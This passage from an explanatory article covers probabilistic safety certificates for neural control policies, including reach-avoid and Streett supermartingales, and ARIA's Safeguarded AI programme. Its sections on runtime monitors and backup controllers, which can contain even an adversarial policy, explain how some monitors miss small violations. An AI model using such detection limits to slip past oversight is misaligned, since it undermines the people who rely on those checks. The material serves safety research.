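So and colleagues cite five later papers that used the false guarantee. Their corrected condition is much stricter. If the noise persists at the edge of the safe region, the push away from the edge must grow without limit as h approaches zero, roughly as fast as 1/h. No real motor can push arbitrarily hard, so an engineer with such noise has to accept a failure probability above zero. One way to guard against false guarantees is to prove the theorem in a proof assistant, as Chatterjee and colleagues did for finite models.

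### Training a certificate with the policy

If the system and the policy are polynomials, convex optimisation can search for a polynomial B. Most neural policies are not polynomials, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a *reach-avoid* specification, which is stronger than safety because it requires the system, with probability at least p, to reach a target without entering an unsafe state on the way.

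Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, is a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by at least a fixed ε > 0 at each step. By the maximal inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. All other runs reach the target, except for a set of probability zero, because the expected value of V cannot keep falling by ε forever without becoming negative. If there is no target and ε = 0, then (1 − p)V is a barrier certificate with γ = 1 − p and c = 0.

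The search alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first policy.
2. The learner trains V, and usually the policy too, to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states. It estimates the expected next value of V from random samples of the noise.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the search ends with a certificate.
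4. Otherwise the verifier returns the states where a check failed. The learner adds them to its training set, the verifier makes its grid finer, and the loop repeats until it succeeds or runs out of time.

The verifier can cover infinitely many states by checking grid points because it has *Lipschitz constants* for the system and both networks. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If every state is within τ of a grid point, the constants give a number K such that the expected fall in V at any state differs from the fall at the nearest grid point by at most τK. The verifier therefore checks that the expected fall is more than τK at every grid point. It also computes a sound upper bound on the expected value of V, where the learner uses noise samples. To do this, it divides the range of the noise into cells, bounds V from above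 on each cell and adds up the bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three systems with two state variables each, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a time limit of three hours. The certified probabilities of success were between 90.4 and 93.3 per cent. In a second experiment, they started with policies that had received only a fifth of the usual training. The search for a certificate failed on all three systems when the policy was fixed, but succeeded on two when the learner could also change the policy, with bounds of 96.7 and 80.9 per cent. This is more evidence for Dalrymple's idea of adjusting a policy until a proof becomes possible. It also means the method is much better at producing a certifiable policy than at certifying one that somebody else has already trained.

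### Bounds close to 1

A success probability of 90 per cent allows one failure in ten, but higher bounds are difficult for this method because V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region. This threshold is 10 for p = 0.9 and a million for p = 0.999999. A function that rises so steeply has a huge Lipschitz constant, so the verifier needs an extremely fine grid.

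Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of V instead. The network then has to climb only from 0 to about 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The condition on the expected fall becomes

log E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε

where V now stands for the logarithmic certificate. In one of their numerical examples, with p = 0.9999, this allows a grid more than 60 times as coarse in each dimension, which means over 3,600 times fewer points for two state variables. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants, and refine the grid only where a check has failed and a finer grid could help.

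The table compares the highest success probabilities that the two groups certified. The times are averages for the logarithmic method and exclude the policy's initial training.

| System | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 96.7% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | Not tried | 99.9999% | 175 s |
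| Pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | Not tried | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | Not tried | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Preliminary test | 4 | Not tried | 99.99% | Up to 90 min |

The highest bound that Badings and colleagues tried was 99.9999 per cent, so the method may be able to go higher on the smaller systems. A bound of 99.99 per cent matches the one in 10,000 in Dalrymple's example specification. The number of state variables is a greater obstacle than the bound. With four variables, only five of ten runs succeeded, even with the longer time limit. Like abstraction, the verifier needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with dimension. Some researchers replace the grid with a solver that works directly on the network's formula, but Badings and colleagues observe that such solvers do not scale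 to large networks. The policies in their tests had three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

The learner-verifier loop can fail even in two dimensions if the task is complicated. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), the task was to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls. The policy sometimes hit a wall, and the loop could not produce a certified policy for the whole task. It succeeded on several shorter trips between rooms, with bounds of about 58 to 75 per cent. The guarantee for a chain of trips is the product of the individual guarantees, so the three trips that complete the crossing have a combined guarantee of at most about 42 per cent.

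The same paper proves that these certificates imply a tighter bound on the probability of failure than the original theorem gave. If V shrinks by at least 1 per cent per step in expectation, and cannot reach the danger level in fewer than N steps, the original bound can be multiplied by 0.99 to the power N. With values typical of the nine rooms, this lowers a bound of 1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent.

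### Temporal logic and completeness

Some requirements concern what keeps happening, rather than what must "never" or "eventually" happen. The island's operator might demand, for example, that if the battery keeps running low, it also keeps being recharged. *Linear temporal logic* is a language for writing such requirements precisely. Software can translate any formula in it into a small automaton that tracks progress, and the modeller adds the automaton's state to the world model, as with the flag that records an earlier blackout. The requirement then becomes a list of *Streett pairs* (A, B), each requiring that if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often.

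A *Streett supermartingale* proves that one pair holds with probability 1. Let A be "charge below 20 per cent" and B "charge above 80 per cent". The certificate is a nonnegative function W whose expected value falls by at least ε on every step from A, does not rise on steps from states between the two levels, and may rise by any finite amount on steps from B. Because W cannot go below zero, the battery can be low infinitely often only if visits to B keep raising W. These conditions need to hold only on a set of states that the system starts in and never leaves.

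Some true properties have no such certificate. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a casino that gives each gambler one dollar and unlimited credit. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfavourable while the gambler is in debt. With probability 1, every gambler eventually falls into debt for good. But the expected number of solvent rounds is infinite, because a fair game can take extremely long to reach zero. If a certificate fell by ε in every solvent round, that expected number would be at most the certificate's starting value divided by ε, so no such certificate can exist.

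Abate and Ichtchenko, whose work ARIA's programme supported, give new rules that cover this case. They split a property into claims that the system eventually enters certain regions and claims that it then stays there, and use a separate certificate for each. Their rules are *complete* for models with countably many states, such as a model whose state is a whole number of dollars. This means that every temporal-logic property that holds with probability 1 has a certificate, and that for properties that hold with lower probability, certificates can prove bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability. The splitting also works for continuous states, but the certificates for eventual entry are known to be complete only for countable ones.

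### Existence and search

Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but not that anyone can find it. For plain safety over T steps, as in finite models, the exact failure probability as a function of state and time is itself a certificate, but it rarely has a usable formula. For unlimited time, *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) cites conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. No algorithm can find a certificate in every case, because an infinite model can encode any computer program. An algorithm that could always prove that a program never halts, when that is true, would solve the halting problem.

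A search for a certificate can fail because the policy is unsafe, the certificate network is too small, training gets stuck, or the verifier's bounds are too loose. An engineer cannot tell from a timeout which of these happened. Abate therefore calls finding the certificate "the practical crux" of the approach.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proposes obtaining a Streett supermartingale from reinforcement learning. Many learning algorithms already estimate a *value function*, the total reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 per step in B, or in any region from which it will never visit A or B again. As the system approaches a reward, the expected value rises because the delay is shorter, so subtracting the value from its maximum gives a function that falls. The paper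 proves that this function is a Streett supermartingale if the policy satisfies the property with probability 1 and the average wait for a reward has a fixed upper limit. A second way of assigning rewards does not require knowing those regions in advance.

The experiments used a maze of 20 by 20 cells in which a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight temporal-logic properties, Abate and colleagues took one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, in agreement with PRISM. But PRISM can already solve models of this size, and the researchers computed the value functions exactly from a system of linear equations instead of learning them. The theorems also cover continuous states, but the researchers left experiments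 on those to future work. The theorems apply only to properties that hold with probability 1, so they cannot yet give a bound such as one in 10,000.

A learned value function would also have to be very accurate. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, and the average wait for a reward is up to 100 steps, the theorem guarantees an expected fall of only about 0.004 per step, on a scale from 0 to 100. An approximation error of that size could make the certificate fail the check even though the policy is good.

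## Wrong models, large policies and the programme's change of course

Critics have challenged all four assumptions behind the case for deploying a certified policy. These are that the world model covers the real environment, that the specification captures the harm, that someone can find a certificate for a policy worth using, and that the deployed policy is the one the proof covers.

### When the model is wrong

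In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or a defective transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of the risk.

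Part of Dickson's critique concerns guarantees of zero failure, which some advocates want but ARIA's programme does not require. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) similarly objects to papers that over-claim, though it supports formal verification itself. But Dickson's main conclusion also applies to probabilistic bounds: at best, there may be guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time".

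The length of time matters because the rule for discretisation error, which adds at most ε per step to the probability of failure, also applies to a wrong model. Here ε limits the *total variation* distance between the real distribution of the next state and the model's, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The rule holds because the model and the real system can run side by side so that, while they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has. If p is the certified bound, then

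P(real failure within n steps) ≤ p + nε

With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, an error of ε = 0.00001 raises the bound to 0.02. An error of ε = 0.001 raises it to 1.01, which is useless. Replacing nε with the exact expression 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ only lowers this to 0.64.

Measuring such a small ε is hard. Suppose the model's only errors are that it rules out some events that can happen, and engineers always notice these events. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of such an event is below 0.00001 per step, the engineers need about 300,000 steps without one, or 34 years of hourly records. For the battery, where ε has to be about one in 100 million, they would need about 30,000 years.

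Modellers can address this by including the likely errors in the model. For example, the one-dimensional controller with the certificate B(x) = x²/4 has a bound of 0.06 over 20 steps when its noise averages zero. Suppose the noise instead has a constant bias of up to 0.01, a tenth of its standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, ε is about 0.04, and the formula above gives a bound of 0.86. If the modeller instead includes the bias in the model as a nondeterministic term and checks the same certificate again, c rises from 0.0025 to about 0.00253, and the bound is about 0.061.

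Mallik and Žikelić automate this for systems that polynomials can describe. They treat each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate for the enlarged system covers every parameter value in a given range. They tested the method on random walks, not on neural controllers. The method covers only the errors the modeller thought to include, so a model that allows for biased wind forecasts may still omit a broken cable.

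### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A *runtime monitor* can detect some errors that nobody listed. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a certificate's condition on its expected next value still holds in the deployed system. Noise alone can cause a single rise in the certificate's value, so the monitor accumulates evidence by placing bets.

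The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. After the step it computes a score W, which is positive if the certificate's value rose by more than the condition allows on average, and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. The score is never below −1, and its expected value is at most zero while the condition holds. The wealth is then itself a supermartingale, so by the maximal inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

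In one example, a robot climbing a hill slips backwards a quarter of the time under the model. A slip scores 3/4 and a step forward scores −1/4. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is 1 if the model is right. If the robot actually slips half the time, the wealth grows by almost 10 per cent per step and typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

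Small violations take much longer to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed for reliable detection grows at most with the inverse square of the average score. If the monitor puts all its wealth on a suitable stake, their formula guarantees an alarm with 95 per cent probability within about 4,800 steps for an average score of 0.1. The bound rises to about 480,000 steps for a score of 0.01.

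The experiments showed the same weakness. When the researchers reduced a linear controller's output by 5 per cent, the condition failed at every step, yet each of three monitors raised the alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. With a 20 per cent reduction, all three raised it in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the monitor. The researchers also altered the environments of 16 neural controllers with certificates from the work of Badings and colleagues. The most sensitive monitor, which gives more weight to observations from nearby states, raised the alarm in 43 per cent of runs, and the other two in about 11 per cent. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, and an alarm may come too late to prevent harm. Giacobbe and colleagues leave to future work the question of how a system should respond to an alarm.

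### What the specification leaves out

Even a perfect model does not help if the specification omits the harm. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that produces misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and the harm depends on where the user posts it. Dickson also argues that, for machines that synthesise DNA, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

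A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the proposals address a narrower question, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. A program can check a sequence against a list without simulating people. But a proof that the synthesiser never makes a listed pathogen does not cover new ones, so the narrower specification answers the objection by covering less of the harm.

Specifications can be wrong even in cryptography, where written standards define the correct behaviour. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with tools for proving properties of code. The proofs ruled out whole classes of defects, but standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications found errors that the proofs missed, including one in an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. The paper proposes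 that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications alongside the usual text and test data. Most of the harms that worry AI researchers have no standards body to do this.

Engineers also cannot safely rely on AI to translate requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that automatic translations usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A valid proof of a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance. To address this, Ammann's 2026 thesis sets out plans for tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also proposes ways for the people at risk to deliberate about how much risk is acceptable. These measures would make errors easier to find, but people would still have to judge whether a specification is adequate.

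### Policies too large to certify

The neural controllers in the verification competition had fewer than a thousand neurons, while frontier language models have many billions of parameters. The backup arrangement in Dalrymple's thesis, which Ammann's thesis retains, is one way to avoid certifying such a large policy on its own. The certificate covers the policy combined with a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

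Suppose, for example, that engineers have used a barrier certificate B to prove that a small backup controller satisfies E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c in every safe state. Before each action of the main controller, the monitor computes E[B(x′)] for that action and allows it if the value is at most B(x) + c. Otherwise, the backup acts. The condition holds at every step whichever controller acts, so the probability of failure within T steps is at most γ + cT. The main controller can be of any size, and even adversarial, because the proof makes no assumptions about it.

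Suppose B(x) = x²/4, the noise has variance 0.01 and c = 0.0025. The state is 1, and the main controller proposes to move it to 0.9 before noise is added. The expected value of B is then (0.81 + 0.01)/4 = 0.205. This is below the limit of 0.2525, so the monitor accepts the proposal. It would reject a proposal to move to 1.1, which would give an expected value of 0.305.

This arrangement reduces performance, because the monitor rejects some actions that would have been safe. It also requires a fast, sound calculation of E[B(x′)], a world model good enough for that calculation, and a backup that works from every safe state. Providing a backup is easy for a battery, which can sit idle, but harder for an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

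Blocking single actions has worked less well for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

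Another way around size is to prove things about the parts of a system and combine the proofs. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, state the conditions for a component with state s, input i, next state u(s, i) and output v(s):

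φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

Here φ is the component's safety specification, α its assumption and γ its guarantee (not the constant γ of a barrier certificate). An engineer must also show that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about inputs from outside, imply every component's assumption. Two components can rely on each other without circular reasoning, because each output depends only on the current state. If both are safe now, both receive acceptable inputs now, so both are safe at the next step.

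With 100 cells per dimension, splitting a six-dimensional model into three two-dimensional components reduces the number of cells from 10¹² to 30,000. But each component's proof has to cover every input that its assumption allows, including inputs that the neighbouring component would never send. The bounds on failure probability also add up, so if each of ten components has a bound of one in 10,000, the bound for the whole system is one in 1,000.

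Capucci and Myers prove general rules for combining certificates but leave practical tools to future work. The rules cover Markov decision processes and *Lyapunov functions*, which show that a system stays near a resting point or returns to it. Combining certificates requires components that have their own specifications. A power grid has such components, but nobody knows how to divide a large language model into them.

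No published certificate bounds the probability of harm from a frontier language model acting in an open environment. The network is too large for existing methods, and nobody has a sound model of the people and computers it might affect or a formal definition of all the ways it might harm them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists five requirements for verifying such agents: soundness, completeness, scalability, a connection to real meaning, and preserving the agent's usefulness. It finds no approach that meets all five.

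### Estimating the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that keeps many hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, the guardrail looks for a plausible hypothesis under which the action would be dangerous, and blocks the action if the danger is too great. This method needs neither a single world model nor a proof about the policy.

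The proof again uses the maximal inequality. If one of the hypotheses is true, then 1 divided by its current probability is a supermartingale. There is therefore at most a δ chance that the true hypothesis's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value. Suppose that probability starts at 1 per cent and δ is also 1 per cent. If the guardrail considers every hypothesis whose probability is at least one in 10,000, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the true one is always among them. The highest probability of harm under any of these hypotheses is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

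This answers part of Dickson's objection, because the method allows for uncertainty about which model is right. But the list of hypotheses must include the true one, or one close enough to it, from the start. A list wide enough to include it may also include hypotheses under which almost every action looks dangerous. In practice a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities and search for the worst plausible hypothesis, and if the search misses that hypothesis, the estimate may be too low. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio's approach could apply to open environments for which no one can write a world model, but with neural approximations it provides an estimate rather than the sound bound of a certificate.

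### The policy that runs

A certificate applies to specific weights, rounding and timing. An update, a different chip or an attacker who replaces the weights can put a policy other than the certified one in control. Verified software offers a partial defence. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that installed formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

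Such proofs have taken a great deal of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that seL4's 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and that re-verifying the kernel after adding one feature took about a person-year. A neural policy raises the same problem, since its owners need a new certificate each time they retrain it.

Donaldson moved from formal verification to random testing because proofs were so hard to scale, but now expects language models to make large proofs much easier. Donaldson had never used the proof assistant Lean before completing a sizeable proof in it with AI help. ARIA now funds Donaldson's Keystone project, in which Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL aim to build verified software for running language models. Such software could help to show that the intended model is producing the answers, but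 not that the answers are harmless.

### ARIA's change of course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand of its programme. The strand would have funded one non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon supply many of these capabilities anyway. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant.

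ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the first-round projects continued. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and his successor, Ammann, published the new thesis in May 2026.

Besides faster progress, another reason was that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, according to the thesis. According to ARIA's programme page, the original plan had also assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this assumption proved false. If an AI system is openly available, anyone can use it without going through a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper does not restrain it.

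The programme now starts with cybersecurity. In a 2026 funding call, it asked teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and likewise predicts that AI coding agents will make it practical on a larger scale.

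Dickson's objection is also weakest in cybersecurity. People wrote the rules that a program follows, so a model of the program can be almost exact, and many security requirements involve no probabilities. For the same reasons, a verified firewall would be little evidence that anyone can bound the failure probability of a neural controller on a power grid. The thesis keeps such bounds as a later aim. It lists barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates that the tools should support, and energy and transport among possible applications. The programme is due to end at the end of 2027.

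Several funded theory projects work directly on certificates, and ARIA lists these as active:

- Abate's project at Oxford, SAINT, concerns the certification of AI agents.
- Giacobbe leads a project at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, and is also an author of the work on monitoring certificates during operation.
- Capucci and Myers each lead a project on the mathematics of combining systems, and their rules for composing certificates came from this funding.
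- Calinescu's project at York, ULTIMATE, is developing a framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance.

ARIA lists another project, on verifying neural networks with tensor methods, as closed. The published results from Abate, Capucci and Myers, such as the complete rules for temporal logic, are mainly theorems. They extend what certificates can express and the ways certificates can be combined, but do not include a certified controller for a real grid or factory.

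The machine-learning strand was cancelled on the assumption that general-purpose models would learn to find the proofs. The successes in Donaldson's account and in *The Prover Is the Judge* support this assumption for mathematics and ordinary software. None of those successes involved a bound on a neural controller's probability of failure, which the cancelled strand was supposed to produce.
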